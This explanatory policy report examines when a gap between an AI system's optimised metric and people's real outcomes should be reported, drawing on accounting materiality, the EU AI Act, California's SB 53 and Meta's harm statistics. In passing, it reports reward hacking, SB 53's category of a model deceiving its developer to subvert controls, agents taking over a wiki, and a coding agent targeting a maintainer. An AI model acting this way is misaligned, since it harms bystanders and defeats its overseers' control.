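# Materiality standards for reporting gaps between an AI system's metric and its real outcomes

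## What a gap between metric and outcome is, and what makes information material

Many organisations use AI systems to decide whom to schedule, what to show or whom to flag, and tune them to improve a number, such as clicks, approval ratings, predicted cost or appointments booked. The number can improve while people fare worse. A *metric-outcome gap* is the difference between the results people would infer from that number and the results measured separately. *Materiality* is the legal test of whether information is important enough to a defined audience that whoever holds it must disclose it. Anyone who writes or applies a reporting rule for AI has to decide how large a gap must be, how long it must last and how many people it must affect before the organisation has to report it. No AI law appears to set such a threshold yet, so most of the usable precedents come from finance, medical devices,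 employment law and vehicle emissions.

In an invented example, 10,000 patients a year need a visit to a clinic. Some miss their appointments, which leaves slots unused. The clinic buys a scheduling model that predicts who will miss an appointment and books a second patient into the same slot. The vendor tunes the model to raise bookings, and bookings rise by 10 per cent. But sometimes both patients come and one has to wait, and some of those who wait go home and don't rebook. The share of patients who need a visit but don't get one within three months rises from 5 to 7 per cent, or 200 more people a year. The manager, who looks at bookings, thinks the model is a success.

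The figures are made up but the design is realistic. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a working model that predicts no-shows and double-books slots to keep a clinic's costs down. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher no-show probability than its other patients. Standard scheduling systems put patients with a high no-show risk into overbooked slots or right after them, and on the clinic's data this made Black patients wait about 30% longer. The schedules still scored well on the clinic's measure, a weighted sum of waiting time, overtime and idle time. When the researchers set the scheduler to minimise the wait of whichever racial group would wait longest, the disparity disappeared and the schedules scored similarly on that measure.

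### Why systems run on proxies

The clinic wants patients to get care, but it can't easily tune a scheduling model on that outcome, because a missed visit appears months later and often in somebody else's records. It can count bookings the same day. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, and the *optimised metric* is the proxy that an organisation trains, tunes or manages a system to improve.

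Online platforms are in much the same position. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Experiments at platforms typically run for three days to three months, but the outcomes the companies care about take a quarter or a year to appear, so staff extrapolate from short-run numbers. Developers of large language models also use proxies. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they train on a reward built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks because they cannot observe the true objective.

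People usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with the real target. In the past, the clinic treated more patients in weeks with more bookings. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a correlation in past data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected value on the real target. Acting on the proxy can change the relationship, so a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Before the clinic used the model, each booked patient had their own slot, but now two patients may share one.

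Taken literally, Goodhart's law is too strong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out mathematical results on when it applies. If large real gains are more common than large discrepancies between proxy and goal, a very high score mostly reflects a real gain, and pushing the proxy up remains useful. As large discrepancies become more common, a very high score mostly reflects error, and further optimisation achieves nothing. If they become more common still, further optimisation does harm, because a stricter cut-off for a top score worsens the expected result among the options that clear it. So a company's use of a proxy as a target is not in itself evidence of a gap, and someone has to check whether one exists.

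Checking for a gap requires an *independent outcome measure*, which tracks what the system should achieve or avoid and comes from a source that nobody optimises the system on. In the example, it is the share of patients without a visit after three months, which the health authority calculates from referral and hospital records. This measure can easily lose its independence. If the vendor starts tuning the model on that share too, it becomes another optimised metric, open to the same distortion. The clinic can't calculate the gap by subtraction, because bookings and missed visits are in different units. It can report that bookings rose by 10 per cent, which suggested more care, while the share of patients without a visit rose by 2 percentage points according to the records.

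### A failure with no alarm

The model does what the vendor built it to do and passes every technical check. The harm appears only in data that the clinic doesn't collect, so nothing prompts staff to call the vendor for a repair, as blank screens would if the booking system crashed.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a measurement blind to a failure if it returns a normal-looking value while the system is failing and no other signal flags the problem. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 19 (53%) were silent in this sense, and came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and not limited to AI systems (it includes the British Post Office's faulty accounting software). It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures may well be higher. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the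 infrastructure that serves language models, warns that silent failures are under-represented in issue trackers and post-mortems for the same reason.

Many silent failures are malfunctions with a bug to find and fix, but a gap between metric and outcome can arise without one, so a reporting rule triggered by malfunctions will tend to miss it. Complaints are a weak substitute. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the companies that provide or deploy a system may be unable to detect diffuse harms, which leaves detection to the people affected. But a patient who walks out of a crowded waiting room knows only about their own visit and can't tell that the rate of walkouts has risen from 5 to 7 per cent.

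In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this kind of harm a *standing condition*. It is ongoing, spread thinly over many people, and has no clear start, end or single event. Their leading example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. Some of those people would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't show how many, so it can't establish by itself how much harm ChatGPT caused.

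A *holdout* addresses this problem. It is a randomly chosen group that stays on an older version of a system, or goes without a feature, so that the organisation can measure long-run effects by comparison. The clinic could leave one patient in ten on the old calendar. If after a year 5 per cent of that group and 7 per cent of everyone else have missed their visit, a bad winter is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups went through it and patients were assigned at random. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook holdout in which a random group of users got a feed with fewer quality filters, notably fewer against clickbait. After one month these users were more active than everyone else by most metrics, with impressions up by about 0.4 per cent. After two years they were less active. Holdouts are expensive to maintain and deny some people any improvements in the new version,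 so platforms tend to keep them for their most important changes.

The workshop participants largely agreed that such reversals are rare and cluster in particular areas, such as content quality, pricing and aggressive monetisation in games. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. This is decent evidence that short-run business metrics predict longer-run ones. It is much weaker evidence about gaps between metrics and outcomes, because neither metric in each comparison measures what happens to the people who use the service.

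### Important to whom, for what decision, judged by whom

Suppose the clinic does learn about the 200 patients. Whether that fact is material depends on whose interests count, what decisions those people face, and who judges materiality.

Accounting has the most explicit definitions of materiality. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements* guides companies that follow international accounting standards. It defines information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's primary users, who are present and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. Regulators and the public may also read the report, but they are not its primary audience. The relevant decisions are financial ones about whether to buy, sell, hold or lend, and how to vote as a shareholder. The company judges what is material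 and does so again at each reporting date. The American test is similar. Atkins (2026), chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), restates it in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*. Under this test, information is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important, which Atkins takes to mean important to financial returns.

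If a listed hospital chain owns the clinic, information about the 200 patients probably fails this test. More bookings bring in more revenue, and the missed visits cost the chain little unless patients sue or a regulator fines it. But the information would matter to a patient choosing a clinic or an inspector deciding which clinics to visit. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant terms. Financial materiality covers what matters to investors. Impact materiality covers what matters to the people a company's activities affect, even if it never costs the company anything. Double materiality requires disclosure of both.

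The choice has large effects in practice. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether, for 1,901 AI incidents, the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk in their SEC filings. The filings covered 67% of system failures, which tend to hurt the company itself, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Even a general sentence about the right type of risk counted as disclosure.

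A publicly run clinic would have a different audience. The International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board (IPSASB) writes accounting standards for governments and their agencies, and its *Definition of Material* (2025) includes the recipients of public services, such as patients, and their representatives among the primary users. It also treats information as material if leaving it out could affect the body's accountability, even if no reader has a decision to make. The definition applies only to financial reports, so it doesn't require a clinic to report missed visits, but a drafter could borrow the wording.

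In most regimes, the organisation first decides whether a gap is material, and a regulator or court may disagree later. This makes sense because the organisation has the data, but it also has the most to lose. Gomez and colleagues observe that the early signs of most AI incidents are visible almost exclusively to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. A clinic manager whose bonus depends on bookings is in the same position.

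### A number or a judgement

A drafter can write the trigger for the clinic's report as a numeric threshold or a principles-based test. Under a *numeric threshold*, the clinic must report whenever the measure reaches a fixed figure, whether or not anyone thinks the change is important. For example, it might have to report any quarter in which the share of patients without a visit is at least 1 percentage point above last year's. Under a *principles-based test*, the reporting organisation applies a standard to the facts. The clinic might have to report any rise that a reasonable patient would want to know about before choosing a clinic.

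*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes legal rules from standards by when their content is set. A law that lists the substances factories may not release into the water supply is a rule, because its content is set before anyone acts. If the law instead forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and a court later decides which ones those were, it is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. The distinction is one of degree, and a standard with published criteria and a partial list of examples is already much like a rule.

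Accounting practice considers both an item's size and its other features. Under the IFRS Foundation's guidance, a company can judge an item material on size alone, without further assessment. A small item may still be material, so the company should also check for features that make it matter more, such as an unexpected change in a trend. These features lower the size threshold, in some cases to zero.

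Any form of trigger will lead to both *over-reporting*, which means reporting gaps that do not matter, and *under-reporting*, which means failing to report gaps that do. In the clinic example, with 2,500 patients a quarter and a true missed-visit rate of 5 per cent, the measured rate will move by about 0.4 points from quarter to quarter by chance alone. A threshold of 0.3 points above the true rate would therefore trigger a report in about one quarter in four when nothing had changed. A threshold of 3 points would almost never cause a false alarm, but would usually leave the 200 patients unreported. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better measurement can reduce both.

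Over-reporting may do more harm than adding paperwork. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents a formal model of money-laundering enforcement in which banks face fines if they fail to report a crime. When the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious. Investigators then have a harder time picking out the serious ones, so more reports can carry less information. The result is about banks, but a health authority with a few inspectors and a thousand clinics would face a similar problem.

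The drafter still has to set three quantities, either as figures or as factors to weigh: the size of the gap, its duration, and the population it affects. Financial regulation already uses the last two. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers technology failures at financial firms, and its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, and a duration of more than 24 hours.

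Each quantity can be read in more than one way. The clinic's gap is 2 percentage points, or a 40 per cent rise in missed visits. The affected population might be the 200 extra patients who went without a visit, the 10,000 on the clinic's books, or the 2,000 (say) whom the model marks as likely no-shows. If all 200 come from those 2,000, the rate in that group has risen by 10 points, though the clinic-wide rate has risen by only 2. Duration can also matter more than size. A rise of 2 points that lasts three years leaves 600 more people without a visit, while a rise of 20 points that lasts a week leaves about 40.

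## What current AI incident rules would catch

Before choosing a size, duration and population for a new trigger, a drafter should check whether existing law already requires a report. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some AI companies to report incidents. Each law lists harms or dangerous events, and none mentions a gap between a metric and an outcome. A gap that develops slowly is therefore covered only if someone can connect it to a listed harm or event. A gap that affects a protected group is the most likely to qualify.

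### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to essential services. Article 73 obliges the *provider* of a high-risk system, which is the organisation that markets it or puts it into service under its own name, to report every *serious incident* to a national market surveillance authority. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms:

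- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the text of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's shared interests in several member states. To meet the deadline, a provider can file an incomplete report first. Because these deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of the incident, they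 put no pressure on companies that never measure outcomes.

The Act doesn't define "incident", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance. A system malfunctions when it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and significant drops in accuracy, though the Commission gives no figure for "significant".

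Suppose a vendor tunes a hiring model to predict which applicants recruiters will shortlist. The model may keep predicting this accurately while the people it favours turn out to be worse at the job. Whether that counts as a malfunction depends largely on what the vendor promised in the documentation. The model still performs as stated if the vendor promised only to predict shortlisting accurately, but an independent measure of job performance could reveal a malfunction if the documentation promised better hires. This gives vendors a reason to promise little, which a drafter could counter by requiring them to state the outcome they expect as well as the metric. Even then, the vendor would have to report a malfunction only if one of the four harms followed.

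The Commission counts an incident as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have, even if the effect is indirect. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the misreading still counts as a cause. This broad definition helps the rules catch gaps between a system's metric and its real outcomes, because the harm usually comes from what staff do with the system's output.

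The draft sets a fairly low threshold for harm to health. An illness that puts one person in hospital can be enough, although a footnote adds that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the harm's scale and scope. The draft gives a figure for the size of a harm only for property, where damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

The Commission's draft sets a higher threshold for reporting breaches of fundamental rights than the Act's wording suggests. Article 3(49) doesn't require a breach to be serious, but the Commission would make it reportable only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive information that calls for no action, which is the over-reporting problem that Takáts modelled for banks. The draft again gives no figures, so providers have to judge for themselves what "significantly"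 and "large scale" mean.

Some of the Commission's examples of rights breaches come close to a metric-outcome gap. In one, a system that rations electricity uses a proxy for household income, and poorer areas systematically lose power. In another, a model ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable that correlates with ethnicity, which delays safe water for disadvantaged groups. But these proxies are inputs that stand in for a personal characteristic, whereas a metric-outcome gap arises when the target stands in for the real goal. The examples suggest that a provider may have to report a system even if it works as built, as long as the harm is discrimination. If the electricity system cut power to too many homes in rich and poor areas alike, the rights-breach part of the definition would probably not apply.

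Article 73 requires providers of AI medical devices, and of systems in sectors with equivalent reporting duties, to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so discrimination matters even more in these cases. Other harms fall under the rules for the provider's sector.

### Guidance still in draft, duties postponed

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to a later notice, reposted by the European Office of Cyprus as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the guidance would be issued during 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reflects legal changes made in July 2026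 and still lists the guidance as a draft. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version, so it could still change the readings above.

The July changes, made by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The reporting duty in Article 73 seems to follow the same dates, which are the ones Latvijas Banka gives for it. Article 73 is outside the postponed sections, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so until they apply, the duty covers no systems.

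Many existing systems will remain outside the Act for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Commission must also issue guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, which is due in September 2027 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). This guidance could matter more for gaps between metrics and outcomes than the incident guidance, because a provider can't report an outcome it has no data on.

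### General-purpose models

One EU reporting duty already in force, Article 55(1)(c), requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, so the Commission refers model providers to its Code of Practice for guidance.

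A provider may report more than the law requires. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discusses a report that OpenAI sent to the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental rights. Hennis thinks the Code made reporting easier, because its signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also has them consider near misses, which the Act never mentions, when they reassess risks. The case is weak evidence of how companies interpret the reporting threshold, because neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed which provision the report fell under. It also involved a wiki full of agents' messages, which is much easier to notice than a slow decline in users' wellbeing.

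The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office gains exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It will also receive serious incident reports. Staff who see reports on several chatbots or feeds might notice a pattern that a national authority would miss, but the change doesn't make a slow gap easier to report.

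### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
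- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A developer has 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services. It must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

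The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Those thresholds don't apply to the other incidents on the law's list. A theft of model weights or a loss of control qualifies if it injures one person, and deception qualifies without any injury.

New York's legislators first tied safety incidents in the RAISE Act to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. In the final version they adopted California's definition instead, which lowered a threshold and added events that are reportable with one casualty or none.

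These rules do little about a model that does its job but leaves people slightly worse off. Nobody has stolen it or lost control of it, and it hasn't deceived its developer. The remaining category is catastrophic harm, which the law measures by casualties from a single incident. If a chatbot tuned for user approval contributed to 60 serious injuries in 60 unrelated conversations, no single incident would exceed the threshold of 50. Gomez and colleagues describe a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below both thresholds. The thresholds are easy to apply, but legislators set them for catastrophes.

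### A stress test of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues, who coined the term *standing condition* for ongoing, thinly spread harm, have tested how well escalation criteria work on actual cases. They didn't run the cases through the AI Act or SB 53. They built their own framework from those laws and from rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and applied it to ten incidents. An assessor works through eight criteria:

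1. *Causation.* Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. *Scope.* Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? If so, the case escalates whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
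4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor considers them together.
5. *Harm.* Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and is it at level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. *Spread.* Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. *Irreversibility.* Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

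The assessor then escalates the case for international coordination, issues an alert so that others can share information or offer support, or discards it. The researchers chose these criteria from 27 candidates. They rejected the number of people affected and the duration of disruption as separate criteria, because both already feed into severity. That choice is questionable for metric-outcome gaps, where a mild harm may matter only because it lasts for years or reaches many people.

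For each incident, the researchers considered whether the framework would have triggered escalation, at which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries involved or access to the developer's data, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
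| Grok users generate sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Police disrupt an alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement | Discard |
| A military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
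| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents with an identifiable cause, such as the espionage case, which escalated immediately. The Grok images and the psychological harm were more difficult. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether a user would have become ill without the chatbot, and most of the individual harms were too small to escalate. Both cases escalated only because the assessors grouped many small harms under the pattern criterion. Even then, on the scale's quantified descriptors, each case scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine scores across categories.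 Both still passed a severity test set at level 4, so the assessors probably used their own judgement in place of the scale.

The researchers identify four patterns in current rules that lead to under-detection, two of which matter less for metric-outcome gaps. First, most triggers require confirmed harm, even where waiting for it is dangerous. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, but AI law has few comparable triggers. With a metric-outcome gap, the harm has usually already happened but is hard to notice. Second, legislators write thresholds that developers can't test in practice. Developers have no instrument for measuring "serious harm to a person's health", and SB 53's figures are measurable but exclude moderate harms.

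The other two patterns would hide most slow gaps. Both the AI Act and SB 53 have companies assess incidents one by one. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions together reach 4 or 5. EU financial firms must add up technology incidents with the same root cause, but neither AI law has a working equivalent.

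Both laws also assume that an incident is a discrete event, but harm can be ongoing. OpenAI estimates that 500,000 users a week show signs of serious mental health problems. Requiring a report whenever harm is present would keep OpenAI reporting constantly, and regulators would soon learn little from the reports, but never requiring one would leave regulators uninformed about harm on that scale.

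As a way out, the researchers propose *tolerance-based monitoring*. A *tolerance* is a level or rate of harm that someone sets in advance, beyond which a firm must escalate or report. Financial firms already compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. The proposal has three steps:

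1. *Agree on categories of harm.* OpenAI counts users with mental health risk factors, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude. The two overlap, but nobody can compare or add the results.
2. *Measure continuously.* Developers currently publish occasional snapshots. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025.
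3. *Set the tolerances.* A firm might have to report a spike above the baseline, a rise that persists for a set period, or a rate that crosses a fixed level.

The order matters because, without shared categories and data, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline. The researchers acknowledge that too few AI incidents have been recorded for reliable baselines, and that private developers own most of the relevant data.

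Ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk, and the researchers accept that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. They assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Omnibus. Their account of the four patterns is more reliable than the ten results because anyone can check it against the wording of the laws. The stress test didn't include a trial of tolerance-based monitoring, so it provides no evidence that such monitoring works for AI.

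### The clinic under each rule

The clinic's scheduling model probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the provider's stated purpose is the main test for sensitive uses. The vendor sells the model to fill appointment slots, and the model doesn't decide who is entitled to care. The rules for regulated products are unlikely to cover it either. In a recital to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council exclude tools intended solely for service efficiency or performance optimisation from the definition of a safety function. An efficiency tool can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, as with software that controls combustion in a gas appliance, but only if it is part of a regulated product, which booking software usually isn't.

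Even if the duty applied, it is doubtful that there has been an incident or malfunction, because the model predicts no-shows as accurately as the vendor promised. A missed visit is also not one of the four harms. A hospital admission caused by an untreated condition is serious harm to health, but the vendor must still connect it to the model. Of the clinic's 10,000 patients, 700 now go without a visit, and 500 would have done so anyway. For a patient picked at random from the 700, the chance that the model was the cause is 200 in 700, or about 29 per cent. That falls short of "more probable than not", one of the phrases in the Commission's draft, but it might still be a "reasonable likelihood", the Act's phrase. With a good holdout, the vendor could be nearly certain that the model had caused about 200 patients to go without a visit, but could not identify any of them.

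The answer could change if the longer waits fell mainly on one ethnic group, as they did at the clinic Samorani and colleagues studied. This resembles the Commission's examples of discrimination. The vendor would then have to decide whether longer waits are a significant interference with patients' rights, and whether one clinic counts as large scale. The vendor would find it harder to avoid reporting if the same thing happened at several hundred clinics.

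The duty for general-purpose models doesn't cover a model that only predicts no-shows. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover it either, because it isn't a frontier model. Even if it were, SB 53's threshold would require more than 50 of the 200 patients to die or be seriously injured in a single incident, rather than over a year of overbooked mornings.

An assessor using the framework from the stress test could group the 200 missed visits as a pattern with one root cause. The pattern would probably still fall below level 4, and containing it requires no international coordination, so the assessor would likely discard the case. That is reasonable for a framework meant to select cases for an international response, but the health authority would remain uninformed.

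Tolerance-based monitoring could catch the gap. If 5 per cent of patients went without a visit before the clinic installed the model, and the tolerance is 1 percentage point above that, a rise to 7 per cent would exceed the tolerance in almost any quarter. Each patient's outcome takes three months to appear, so the health authority would have its first full quarter of results about six months after the model went live. But if the authority began measuring only after installation, it would record 7 per cent as the baseline, see no abnormal change, and never receive a report.

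## Putting the metric and the outcome in comparable terms

To judge the size of a gap, people need to measure the metric and the outcome in the same unit, for the same population and period, and with the same definition of harm. A tolerance of 1 percentage point means little if the two percentages have different denominators. At the clinic, the vendor counts bookings and the health authority counts patients, and one patient can have several bookings.

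The best-documented real example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta publishes figures on how often people view harmful posts. It has also surveyed its users about harmful posts, but left the results out of its public reports. A group of American states compared the two sets of figures in their *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2023) and accused Meta of misleading the public. The published figures they cite are mostly around 0.05%, while some of the survey figures are above 20%, but much of that difference arises because they are in different units.

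### Views and people

Meta's published measure is *prevalence*, the share of all content views that go to content breaking its rules. The states at one point describe prevalence as the percentage of posted content that Meta removes, but soon afterwards quote a 2019 Meta post that defines it by views. The two measures can differ a lot, because each removed post counts equally toward the removal percentage, while its effect on prevalence depends on how many views it got before removal, which could be none or a million.

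Meta has run at least two surveys that ask users what they have seen or experienced, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) and the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Prevalence is close to an optimised metric, because Meta's staff worked to reduce it. The surveys are closer to an independent outcome measure, although Meta runs them. According to the complaint, an internal memo described TRIPS as "our north star, ground-truth measurement".

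For the third quarter of 2021, Meta reported that less than 0.05% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. In an internal survey that year, 6.7% of Instagram users said they had seen self-harm content in the past seven days. For bullying and harassment, Meta reported 0.05–0.06% of views, while 28.3% of surveyed users had witnessed bullying in the past seven days and 8.1% had been a target of it.

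Someone who compares 0.05% with 6.7% might conclude that Meta understated the problem by a factor of more than 100. That doesn't follow, because the figures differ in every respect that matters:

| | Prevalence | Internal survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Views | People |
| Population | All views, so heavy users count for more | Users who answered the survey |
| Period | One quarter | The past seven days |
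| Harm | Content that breaks Meta's rules | Whatever the respondent regards as self-harm content or bullying |

### Converting views into people

A person who views hundreds of posts a week has hundreds of chances to come across a harmful one. Suppose that each view carries the same risk *p* of showing harmful content, independently of every other view. The chance that one view is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* views are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful view is therefore

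1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *P* is the share of users who report an exposure, the number of views needed to produce it is

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For self-harm content, with *p* at 0.0005 and *P* at 0.067, this gives about 139 views a week, or 20 a day. For bullying, with *p* at 0.00055 (the middle of Meta's range) and *P* at 0.283, it gives about 605 views a week, or 86 a day. Both numbers are plausible for someone who scrolls through a feed every day. The published figures and the survey results can therefore both be correct, but a reader would be wrong to take "less than 0.05%" to mean that few people see such content.

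The same calculation works for another pair of figures in the complaint. Meta reported that about 0.05% of views on Facebook in the fourth quarter of 2020 were of violent and graphic content, while roughly 10 to 13% of surveyed users said they had seen graphic violence. Between 211 and 278 views per user would produce those shares.

The two Instagram results imply different values of *n*, 139 for self-harm and 605 for bullying, but a user views the same number of posts in a week whichever harm the survey asks about. At 605 views, a 0.05% risk per view would expose 26% of users to self-harm content, nearly four times the share in the survey. The mismatch may arise partly because "less than 0.05%" is only a ceiling. A true rate of about 0.011% would fit both 605 views and 6.7% of users.

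The other likely answer is that the views aren't independent, because recommendation systems show people more of what they have already engaged with. In March 2021, Meta researchers used a test account on Instagram to follow accounts related to eating disorders, and Instagram then suggested more accounts related to anorexia. Harmful views therefore tend to cluster on some users, so fewer people are exposed than the formula predicts, but each of them is exposed more often.

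The survey contains evidence of such clustering. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, users who reported seeing self-harm content said they saw it 3 to 4 times on average, and the averages for hate speech and unwanted sexual advances were similar. If exposures were independent and only 6.7% of users had any, those users would have averaged about 1.04 exposures. At 3 to 4 exposures each, the average across all users is 0.20 to 0.27 exposures a week. Dividing by 0.0005 gives about 400 to 540 views a week, which is much closer to the bullying result than 139 is. This assumes that users remembered the number of exposures correctly and counted over the same seven days.

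Harmful views can be spread across many users or concentrated on a few without changing prevalence, as a larger invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 users view 500 posts each in a week, and prevalence is 0.05%, which gives 2,500 harmful views. If those views are distributed at random, about 2,200 users see at least one harmful post. If the recommendation system directs all of them to the same 100 users, only 1% of users are exposed, but they see 25 harmful posts each. The second case may well be worse if the posts encourage self-harm and the 100 users are already at risk, so a reporting rule should cover both the number of people affected and the number of exposures per person.

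Whatever the pattern of exposure, the share of users who see something harmful can't be larger than the average number of harmful views per user, which is *n* times *p*. If rule-breaking bullying makes up 0.055% of views, the average user must view at least 515 posts a week for 28.3% of users to see it, even if nobody sees it twice. Meta knows how many posts people view, so it can check this. If the true average were 300, the survey respondents would have to be unusually heavy users, or be counting things that prevalence leaves out.

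### Breaking a rule and causing distress

People who answer a survey almost certainly count content that prevalence leaves out. Meta explains in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that it removes content that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, but allows people to discuss these subjects to raise awareness and seek support. A user who reads a friend's account of recovering from self-harm may reasonably tell a surveyor that they saw self-harm content. The post doesn't count toward prevalence because it breaks no rule, and it may have helped the user.

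The states' complaint also cites Meta research in which about 3% of daily users saw bullying on any given day. Even if a completely different 3% saw it each day, no more than 21% of users could have seen it in a week, and the total would be lower if some users saw it on several days. Yet 28.3% of respondents said they had seen it in the past seven days. Either they were using a broader definition of bullying than the researchers behind the 3% figure, or they were more active than the average user, or some of them were remembering earlier incidents.

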